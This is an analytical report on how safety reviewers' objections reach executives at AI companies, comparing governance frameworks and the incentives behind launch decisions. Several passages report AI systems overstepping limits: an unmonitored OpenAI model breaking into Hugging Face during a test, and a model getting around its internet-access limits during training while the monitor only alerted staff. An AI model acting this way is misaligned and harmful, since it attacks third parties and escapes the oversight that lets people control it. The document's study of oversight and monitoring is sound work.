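# Safety objections inside AI companies and what executives do with them

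## How safety objections reach the people who decide

Companies that build advanced AI systems employ people to look for dangers in them. These reviewers test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether the company would notice if the model ignored its instructions. Their findings go to executives, who usually make the final decision and are also responsible for revenue, release dates and keeping up with competitors.

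Suppose a company plans to launch a model on Monday, but a reviewer who has tested it thinks it needs four more weeks of testing. Who hears her objection, and who decides whether to delay the launch?

An objection is an internal statement by staff that a planned or current action is unsafe or under-tested. In advisory review, also called consultative review, executives must hear the reviewer's conclusion but may reject it. Binding review can stop or delay a decision without the chief executive's consent. An override is a decision to proceed, made by someone with authority after hearing an objection. If an objection never reaches the executive who approves a launch, the executive has not overridden it, and the company would need a different fix.

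Most of the written rules are in safety frameworks, the documents in which developers publish which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards each level requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that twelve companies published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. It scores the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria across four dimensions, one of which is risk governance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, lists accountability among the features the policies share. It defines accountability as internal and external oversight to "encourage adequate execution" of the policy. A company can have plenty of oversight that encourages execution and still give no reviewer the power to hold a launch.

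### Five stages of an objection

Someone has to notice a problem, raise it, get a hearing, receive a decision, and then live with the consequences. A safety objection can fail at any of these stages.

Noticing a safety problem depends on testing. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model goes through automated evaluations before launch, and staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report. Slower "deep dives" may follow, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to make the model misbehave. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that any one-time test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and techniques may draw out more later. This gives a reviewer who wants four more weeks a strong argument for further testing.

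Sometimes nobody raises an objection because nobody sees what the model is doing. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. A model's monitorability is how far people can detect what it is doing, especially by reading its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating monitorability both during training and before deployment.

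The companies have set up formal channels for staff to raise concerns. OpenAI lets any employee report violations of its framework or problems with how the company carries it out, and promises to track and investigate these reports. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, also lists employee escalation among the ways the company may learn of a safety incident. The May 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to a process for staff to report possible noncompliance anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy.

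These channels are better suited to reporting a broken rule than to raising a difference of judgement. The reviewer may find the evidence thin even though every test on the list was run, so she has no breach to report. Her objection will probably go up through ordinary management with her name on it.

An objection is heard when it reaches someone who can act on it, in a form that person will read. A four-page objection may be reduced to one line in a summary. After the decision, the objector's next assignment or promotion is still to be settled, as is whether she wants to stay. The frameworks deal mainly with models and contain little guidance on this last stage.

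### The path at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most explicit account of who advises and who decides. Its December 2023 framework, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises, already included a Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. The April 2025 version sets out the steps in detail.

The group receives the Capabilities Report and judges whether the model has reached a threshold. "High" means that the model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Critical" means that the model introduces a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. A model at either level needs safeguards, and the Safeguards Report describes how well they work. The group can then recommend launch, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards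 inadequate and propose others. A request for four more weeks would count as further evaluation.

The group's recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Neither the reviewer, who advises the group, nor the group can block the launch. A board committee can review the leadership's decision, and the board can reverse it.

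Advisory review normally obliges leadership at least to listen, but OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The group undertakes to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which gives a reviewer some reason to ask for less time than she wants, such as one week instead of four.

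The group has the final say only when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. It also approves the threat models, which are written accounts of how a capability could lead to catastrophe. Its powers are therefore strongest early on, over what the company must examine, and weaken as the launch approaches.

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin reported that OpenAI said the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI does not appear to have published a complete replacement by late November. On 1 September it rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, which still cited the existing framework. Yet in 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and had promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards to a Critical standard. The September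 post has a section on safeguards for critical capabilities, so OpenAI may believe it kept the promise, but in that case it set the standard in a launch announcement without changing the governing document.

In a larger change, OpenAI now wants structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity's risks are acceptable, an idea OpenAI borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

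In a dissent report, a colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The training team must respond to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a research vice-president, the chief scientist and the head of safety, who is the most senior person whose main duty is safety, whatever their title. Each of these leaders can veto the run, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

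On paper, this comes close to binding review and gives dissent a fixed place in the procedure. But 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal, describes what reviewers *should* be able to do, under recommendations that OpenAI had begun to put into practice and expected to adjust. The veto also covers training runs, whereas the reviewer in the example wants to delay a launch. And the veto is strictly binding only if the chief executive cannot lift it, and neither account includes a rule on that.

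By 18 November OpenAI was describing a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also reported holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which is roughly what the imagined reviewer is asking for. The Safety Advisory Group's role alongside this review is less certain. The 2025 text had the group assess every covered deployment, whereas the company's determinations now "may be reviewed" with the group.

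### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in October 2024, staff also wrote a Capability Report. To keep a model under the existing safeguards, they had to make the case that it was still far enough from a dangerous threshold. The report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together made the final decision.

The officer's power depends on what "together" means. If the decision needed both people's agreement, the officer could block it and the review was binding. If the chief executive prevailed whenever they disagreed, the officer was a very senior adviser. The reviewer could only advise. The officer's post has also gone to people with other large jobs. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* names Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer, as successor to Sam McCandlish, co-founder and chief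 technology officer. A co-founder can argue with a chief executive on roughly equal terms, but he may also be reviewing work he helped to plan.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so version 2 is reliable only up to 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. Version 3.0 includes Risk Reports and rules for their external review. According to the changelog for version 3.2, of 29 April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, has authority to request such a review and to approve the choice of reviewers. These powers involve more people in scrutiny but do not in themselves let any of them stop a launch.

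Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in February 2025, when a model reached an alert threshold, a response plan went for review and approval to corporate bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The power to approve is stronger than the power to recommend, since a council could presumably cause a delay by withholding approval. But the framework named these councils only as examples, so an outsider could not tell which of them would hear a given objection.

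| Decision | Who reviews | Who decides | Can the reviewer block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, launch (2025 framework) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | No, advises only |
| OpenAI, frontier training run (September 2026 guidelines) | Senior leaders, including research, safety and the chief scientist | The same leaders, each with a veto | Yes, where OpenAI has put the guidelines into practice |
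| Anthropic, capability decision (version 2, to February 2026) | Staff who write the Capability Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff advise; the officer shares the decision |
| Google DeepMind, response plan (February 2025) | Corporate councils | Corporate councils | Councils can withhold approval; staff advise |

In every row, only senior people have the power to block, if anyone does, so a tester who finds a problem needs one of them to take her side.

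### Four pressures on the decision

Four pressures affect whether that happens. One is promotion, because the people who review launches often depend for it on the people who want to launch. OpenAI's leadership chooses the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decline to reappoint them after a year. The September guidelines are meant to make career incentives favor safety instead. Leaders responsible for a training run would be judged on its safety case and any incident response in their own performance reviews, 凤凰网 reported.

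Boards and investors can also push a chief executive toward caution or toward revenue, and a four-week delay costs money either way.

Safety work is under pressure from deadlines, and it takes resources from model development. In 2025 OpenAI gave more frequent launches as a reason to rely on automated tests, which keep pace with releases better than slow expert studies do. The monitoring that OpenAI made mandatory in August for its most capable training runs adds about 20 per cent to the computing they need, according to Constantin. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, told reporters that teams would have to wait for as long as it took to bring their runs up to the requirements. At the same briefing Pachocki spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance, and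 to prepare for similar development elsewhere. Both statements can be sincere, and the reviewer has to work with both the requirement to wait and the pressure to move quickly.

The last pressure is leaders' preference for quick decisions. An executive who values speed may treat a request for more evidence as indecision. The no-filibuster clause prevents a committee from delaying such an executive indefinitely, but it also lets the executive skip a committee with unwelcome findings.

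### Outcomes, and the ones outsiders see

Five outcomes cover most of what can happen. Executives may adopt the objection and delay the launch by four weeks. They may adopt it in part, perhaps by allowing two more weeks or by releasing to a small group while testing continues. They may override it and launch on Monday. The company may retaliate against the objector, which means dismissing, demoting or otherwise penalising her for objecting. Finally, the objector may leave. The last two outcomes concern the person and can accompany any of the others, so a company may adopt an objection and still punish the person who raised it.

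Outsiders tend to hear more about the safety objections executives override than the ones they accept, because an overridden reviewer has a grievance and perhaps a reason to call a journalist. When a reviewer asks for a four-week delay and gets it, the public sees only the model's release.

OpenAI commits to documenting its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning internally, and lets employees request a summary. It promises the public only test results and the reasoning behind major deployments, with redactions where necessary. Because publication follows a launch, an objection that stops a launch may leave no document that outsiders can read.

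Some invented numbers show how far this can mislead. Suppose staff raise 100 objections, and executives adopt 80 and override 20. Half of the overridden ones reach the press, and so do 2 of the 80 adopted ones. The public then knows of 12 cases, 10 of them overrides, and would put the override rate at 83 per cent when the true figure is 20. In general, if *o* is the true share of overrides, *p* the chance that an override becomes public and *q* the chance that an adopted objection does, the visible share is

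*op* / (*op* + (1 − *o*)*q*).

The share of published objections that executives overrode equals the share among all objections only if overridden and accepted objections are equally likely to become public (leaving aside the cases where executives override everything or nothing). Nobody outside the companies knows either likelihood, so published cases cannot show how often executives override objections. Published cases also leave out the objections that staff thought of but never made.

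The bias can also go in the opposite direction, since a company may advertise its restraint. OpenAI has talked openly about pausing work on Astra, but the announcements present the pause as the company's act. An outsider cannot tell whether executives agreed to a reviewer's request or decided on the pause unprompted after the Hugging Face breach. Even the existence of a safety team can be disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

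Outside assessors may improve the record somewhat. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent groups, one of which, Apollo Research, is to place six people inside the company for four months. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell its assessors only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal. A private conversation about an objection that executives quietly accepted or ignored is hard to confirm without OpenAI's attestation.

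## The view that advisory review gives way under pressure

Several people who have left AI companies think advisory review tends to fail when caution is expensive. The chief executive may hear a reviewer's objection in full, believe it, and launch anyway. A delay costs the company money, most of the harm from a launch would fall on other people, and a reviewer who can only advise cannot change either fact.

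### What former insiders have said

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats on OpenAI's board after the board tried to remove the chief executive in November 2023. The following year they argued in The Economist against letting AI companies govern themselves. *The Illusion of Self-Governance in AI and the Need for Regulation*, a supportive commentary from The Digital Speaker, describes OpenAI as an experiment in balancing profit with ethics that exposed the conflicts inside a self-regulating company. Toner and McCauley saw those conflicts first-hand, but only at one company, and they wrote soon after losing a dispute there.

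Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act on human goals and values), resigned in May 2024. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote in a statement quoted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He also described his team, Superalignment, as "struggling for compute", according to Lawfare, although OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the company's computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as Leike and its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had left.

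Lawfare's explanation is that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. A less damning one is that safety and product teams compete for the same chips, and a team that can only ask for chips will tend to lose. A shortage of computing power is different from an overridden objection, but it can prevent the tests that would have produced the objection. Sutskever left in the same week and sounded much happier than Leike. In his farewell, reprinted in thezvi's *OpenAI*, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". People are usually polite in farewells, so this is only weak evidence against Leike.

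David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary. He blamed the company's culture, which he said begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

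Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of data, and had no part in safety review. He worked first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned on 8 September 2026, writing that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure around it, but did not call it fake. He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and had found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays his interview with the Wall Street Journal. He still concluded that competing companies will inevitably compromise on safety. If he is right, replacing OpenAI's leaders with more careful people would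 help less than one might hope.

All of these people had left or lost their posts, so their statements are better evidence that insiders felt pressure than of how often executives gave in to it. But the alarm is not confined to people with a grievance. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's post that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He thought that Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He evidently still thinks the work is worth continuing from inside.

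### The incentive argument

The argument behind these statements has four premises. Delay would certainly cost money, and everyone in the company can see that cost. The harm from going ahead is uncertain and would fall mostly on outsiders. Executives answer to the people who would pay for the delay, chiefly investors. An adviser can describe the danger but cannot change who would lose money from a delay or who would be harmed without one.

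A sensible executive could accept the reviewer's analysis and still override her, as an example with invented figures shows. A four-week delay would cost the company $100 million. The reviewer sees a 2 per cent chance that launching on Monday will cause $20 billion of harm, which is an expected harm of $400 million. Assume for now that four weeks of testing would remove the danger entirely and that nobody outside the company loses anything by waiting. Delay is then better for everyone taken together, by $300 million. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, its own expected loss from launching is $40 million, which is $60 million less than the cost of delay.

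Write *C* for the cost of delay, *p* for the probability of harm, *H* for its size and *s* for the share that falls on the company. Delay is better for everyone together when *pH* is greater than *C*, but the company gains from delay only when *spH* is greater than *C*. The two tests disagree whenever

*C*/*H* < *p* < *C*/(*sH*),

which here means any probability between 0.5 and 5 per cent. The reviewer's 2 per cent is inside that range, so she loses.

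Outside that range, her advice works. If she found evidence that the chance of harm was 6 per cent, the company's own expected loss would be $120 million, and even an executive who cared only about the company would listen to her and wait. The argument therefore predicts that advisory review fails only when the probability of harm is in a middle range, where the risk is worth taking for the company but not for the public.

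The reviewer can also be wrong to ask for the delay. If four more weeks of testing would remove less than a quarter of the danger, the benefit to everyone is under $100 million and the company should launch. It should also launch if customers would lose more than $300 million by waiting.

### What would change the executive's answer

In each row of the table below, the delay still costs $100 million, and the executive compares that cost with the expected loss the delay would prevent.

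| What changes | Expected loss averted, as the executive counts it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $40 million | Launch |
| Courts make the company pay for 30% of the harm | $120 million | Delay |
| Harm would also cost the company $4 billion in lost business | $120 million | Delay |
| The executive counts a fifth of outsiders' losses as if they were the company's | $112 million | Delay |
| The executive counts all of outsiders' losses, but a rival launches anyway and delay averts only a fifth of the harm | $80 million | Launch |

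Liability reverses the company's decision once it expects to pay for more than a quarter of the harm. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so one with $5 billion in assets could pay for at most a quarter of a $20 billion harm, however strict the law, and a smaller share of any larger harm.

Compulsory insurance could partly solve this. An insurer covering the whole harm would charge at least $400 million to cover a launch on Monday and very little for the same launch four weeks later, so the executive would see the danger in the premium. However, the insurer would need to know the 2 per cent figure, and the people best placed to estimate it work for the company. According to an article in Fortune (2026), real insurers have no trusted third party to tell them how large the catastrophic risks are, and independent verification of AI systems could provide one.

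Reputation has the same effect as liability if the company expects to lose more than $3 billion in business after an accident. That loss depends on customers having another supplier and learning whose model did the damage, which they wouldn't after a cyberattack that nobody could trace.

A leader's own concern for outsiders leads to delay even when that concern is slight. An executive need only value a dollar of outsiders' losses at 17 cents of the company's money. Most people would consider that a low standard, and the leaders of AI companies profess a much higher one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for regulation to control the risks, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times.

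Acting on such concern may be harder than expressing it. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote on leaving in February 2026 that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He did not specify why he was leaving, so his remark is weak evidence.

Competition is a stronger explanation. In the last row of the table, the executive cares about outsiders as much as about the company but still launches, because a competitor will release an equally risky model anyway. Coxon gave a similar account of Anthropic, writing that staff there understand the risks but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* includes a Turkish translation of his thread. If delay would also cost the rival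 $100 million, a joint delay would cost the two companies $200 million and avert the full $400 million of expected harm, so both should wait, although neither has a reason to wait alone.

Competition may also raise the probability of harm. Steven Adler, who had led safety work for OpenAI's product launches, announced in January 2025 that he had left the company. He warned that no company had a solution to alignment and that "the faster we race, the less likely that anyone finds one in time" (Fortune, 2025). On his view, the 2 per cent is partly due to haste, so competition makes the delay the reviewer is asking for more valuable as well as harder to get.

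### Objections to the premises

Delay may be less certain to set a company back than the argument assumes, because launching or testing too early can cause a longer delay later. Albergotti (2026) noted in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* that OpenAI slowed its frontier model work over safety concerns in August 2026, the month after its agents broke into Hugging Face. An executive who had foreseen this would have thought a few weeks of extra precautions in June worthwhile. OpenAI told Robinson that it does pause training or hold back models "when we need to slow down".

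This is a good reason for executives to delay more often than the simple arithmetic suggests. It is weaker evidence that they do so on advice, because the slowdown came after a break-in the whole industry had heard about. By then the drawbacks of carrying on were as visible as those of stopping. The reviewer in the example can point only to a probability, and nothing has gone wrong yet.

The premise that harm falls on outsiders fits a cyberattack on somebody else's hospital, but not the disaster Coxon fears, which would kill the executives too. He also wrote, in a post quoted by Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, that senior people who choose their words carefully for the press "express fear privately". A purely selfish person who expected a launch to kill them would cancel it.

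Holders of the view can answer that cancelling achieves little if a rival goes ahead, and that some executives do not really believe in the danger. Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the risk, and Robinson's complaint about optimism is similar. But the second answer weakens the incentive argument. If executives put the chance of harm at 0.1 per cent when it is 6 per cent, better evidence could change the decision without any change in incentives, and producing that evidence is a reviewer's job. Robinson and Coxon are describing somewhat different failures, because an over-optimistic executive needs persuading, while one caught in a race may already agree with the reviewer.

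OpenAI's board can reverse its leadership's decisions, and independent trustees can elect most of Anthropic's board. Both arrangements exist partly to limit the influence of investors, who bear the cost of delay. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not overcome these incentives. They gave no argument for this claim. Eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI, so they may have had in mind its board's failed attempt to remove Altman seven months earlier.

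Commercial pressure has grown since. The Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to go public within a year, which will add many investors with an interest in prompt launches. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who left OpenAI in February over its introduction of advertising, warned that the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules", according to Tech Brew (2026). Her warning was about advertising and what users confide, but people worried about catastrophe have reason to extend it to promises about safety.

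Executives also hear from politicians and from staff, some of whom urged them to pause after Coxon resigned. Outsiders are at a disadvantage because they know less. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), Toner told a Senate subcommittee that she would focus on the gap between the discussion inside leading AI companies and the discussion outside them. Hilton and colleagues complained that companies had only weak duties to share safety information with governments and none to share it with civil society. That complaint is now partly out of date because OpenAI has written a governance framework to comply with Californian and European law.

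The claim that an adviser cannot change incentives is the most open to doubt. Once the reviewer has put her 2 per cent in writing, the company can no longer plead ignorance if the harm occurs. With her memo on file, a court that might have made the company pay for a tenth of the damage could well make it pay for a third, and the executive who reads the memo knows this. But the memo changes his incentives only if someone outside the company can eventually obtain it, and a company that fears the added liability may prefer its reviewers to write less down.

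Some of the executives now publicly agree with their critics. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind*, an essay on the dangers of AI. He wants companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Amodei called for a slower pace a few days later. Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, two people who attended the meeting told the Times.

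All this does not prove that the advisers got through, because Altman offered to slow down on the condition that rivals did too. An executive in the last row of the table would make the same offer, and would launch on Monday if rivals did not slow down. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the Times that companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed on a slowdown among themselves. If that fear is justified, even leaders who accept the objection may need government permission to act on it.

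### Binding review or outside rules

The incentive argument most directly supports binding review. A reviewer who could stop the launch, and who counted everyone's losses equally, would compare $400 million with $100 million and take her four weeks. But she would still work for the company, which sets her pay and could replace her with someone more agreeable next year. If a rival were about to launch anyway, she would also face the same $80 million figure as the executive, and might reasonably approve the launch.

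For that reason, the people who worry most about competition want rules from outside the companies. Coxon told the Journal that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans across a wide range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated industry-wide slowdown. He was fairly hopeful about coordination, writing that the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on a pace. But he thought preventing a global race might require a step as drastic as temporarily banning improvements to models' capabilities. Toner and McCauley, who argue against self-governance, also call for regulation.

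Hilton and colleagues asked for something more modest, which was to let warnings out of the building. They wanted companies to make four commitments:

- to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and never to punish such criticism by withholding money that a person has already earned;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
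- to let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories accepted that staff should try the anonymous channel first, once an adequate one exists. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses on illegal conduct, and taking many of the risks that worried them was not yet illegal. The reviewer in the example has the same problem, since launching on Monday breaks no rule. William Saunders, one of the signatories, explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the principles should allow concerns to be dealt with without relying on trust in the company. None of the four principles would delay a launch, but they would make ignoring the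 reviewer riskier, because regulators and customers might find out.

Robinson is the least convinced that rules are the answer. In *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*, Сизов (2026) reports his argument that the debate has to go beyond particular rules or new laws to the culture of the companies. He asked companies to draw much more on safety expertise from other fields. Before anyone builds much more capable systems, he wanted new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. The examples he wants companies to follow are nuclear power and aviation, where engineers add layers of backup because they assume people will make mistakes.

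One of his examples is an OpenAI model that got around the limits on its internet access during training. The monitoring system should have shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*. A law requiring companies to monitor their training runs would not have prevented that failure, because OpenAI already had a monitor.

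## The view that researchers' bargaining power makes executives listen

An executive who overrides a safety objection may lose the people who agreed with it, a risk the incentive argument leaves out. Some people in and around the AI companies think this risk is high enough to make advisory review work. Frontier research depends on a small number of scientists whom rivals would gladly hire, and many of them care about safety, so executives have to keep them reasonably satisfied even where no rule requires it.

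Curi (2026) set out this view in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, published by Axios on 2 October. She reported that competition for the most sought-after researchers in 2025 pushed their pay into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Their employers also largely let them post what they like about the AI race on X. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers. This investor saw a commercial reason for caution, although the incentive argument places investors on the side of an early launch.

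In the companies' friendlier account, leaders share the concern and don't need to be pressed. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company has a lot of internal debate, but that what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy positions. If leaders and staff already agree, a company may do what its staff want without yielding to them. The informative cases are those where executives changed a position after staff objected.

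### Exit and voice

The usual terms for this kind of bargaining come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Managers listen more closely to people who could leave. But easy exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality, and would complain most effectively, tend to leave first. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from trucks, partly because the customers most likely to complain had switched.

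A threat to leave strengthens an objection only if the decision affects whether the person goes. In the earlier example, a four-week delay cost the company $100 million and averted only $40 million of its own expected loss, so the executive launched. Now suppose that losing a researcher would cost the company *L*. She leaves with probability *a* if the executive launches on Monday and *b* if he waits. The company gains from delay when

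*spH* + *L*(*a* − *b*) > *C*,

which here means that *L*(*a* − *b*) must be more than $60 million. The figures in the table are invented.

| Who might leave | Cost if they go | Chance of leaving after a launch | Chance after a delay | Expected cost of overriding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tester | $3 million | 50% | 5% | $1.35 million | Launch |
| One leading researcher | $300 million | 30% | 5% | $75 million | Delay |
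| The same researcher, already set on leaving | $300 million | 90% | 90% | $0 | Launch |
| The researcher in the second row, plus an equally valuable colleague who dislikes delays | $300 million each | 30%; colleague 5% | 5%; colleague 15% | $45 million | Launch |
| Fifty testers acting together | $150 million | 50% | 5% | $67.5 million | Delay |

The tester who found the problem has almost no bargaining power, so she needs a leading researcher or 49 colleagues to take up her objection. A researcher's pay is only a rough guide to *L*, because the company stops paying a researcher who leaves. It loses the researcher's value above that pay, plus whatever harm the researcher does it by working for a rival.

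Hirschman also saw that some harms follow people after they leave. Parents who move their child out of a failing public school still live among the people it educates. A researcher who expects AI to cause a catastrophe cannot escape it by resigning. This gives her a reason to stay and argue, but it also makes her threat to leave less believable, especially if she thinks the rivals are no safer. Jacob Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for safety reasons before he gave up on both companies.

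Hirschman also wrote, drawing on an account of officials who doubted the Vietnam War, that a doubter who becomes the official dissenter becomes predictable, and colleagues learn to give his objections less weight. A safety reviewer is close to that position from her first day, since everyone expects her to object. An executive would be more surprised if the same request for four more weeks came from the engineer who built the model.

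### State bills and a cancelled donation

Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI away from opposing regulation and the candidates who supported it, and towards working with lawmakers in several states. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent auditing.

People tend to overrate their own part in a success, so it helps that one of Curi's sources confirmed the influence while deploring it. This source, who is close to the Trump administration, said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in policy. (A White House official called the company an incredible partner.)

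But OpenAI also had other reasons to move. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had adapted to a political backlash and to closer scrutiny of safety incidents. They expected some regulation anyway and preferred to shape it. State lawmakers were pressing too. On 3 September the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). A company also gives up little by endorsing a bill at the last minute if the bill was going to pass regardless. Staff probably had some influence on these positions, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much.

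The political donation is better documented. In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on American elections). The group backs candidates who oppose tight restrictions on AI, and had said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Brockman told OpenAI staff in June he had "no plans to donate more at this time". He wrote on Slack that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the group had become "for people here".

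Staff appear to have asked the company for something smaller. Transformer reported in *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* that employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, at a tense meeting in May to clarify the company's relationship with the group. Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed a public statement for staff on 1 June. In that statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, OpenAI wrote that it had never donated to a super PAC and that employees who make political donations speak only for themselves.

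Some employees were pleased with the statement, although it gave them less than they may have thought. Transformer found that it left out that Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future. The head of an affiliated group had also told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders. Leading the Future denied that it or its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI.

Lovely's headline credits employees with forcing Brockman to back down, and Brockman's message is good evidence for that. He cited the effect on staff as a concern, and he told staff but made no public announcement, so he was probably not seeking good publicity. But the second payment was already late when employees confronted Lehane in May, which makes their influence less clear. Leading the Future had said in February that the money would arrive by the end of March. Earlier complaints may have delayed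 it, or the delay may have had nothing to do with staff.

Outsiders have also claimed credit. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* reports that Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, responded that "the pressure is working", referring to progressives' efforts to make the group toxic. Brockman may also have had doubts about the group itself, since he said in a May interview that he did not agree with all its spending decisions. The group spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who favours AI regulation. Bores lost, but Fortune (2026) reported that the winner promised to pursue the same AI agenda. That result came too late to explain the June message, and it is unlikely to have made Brockman reconsider.

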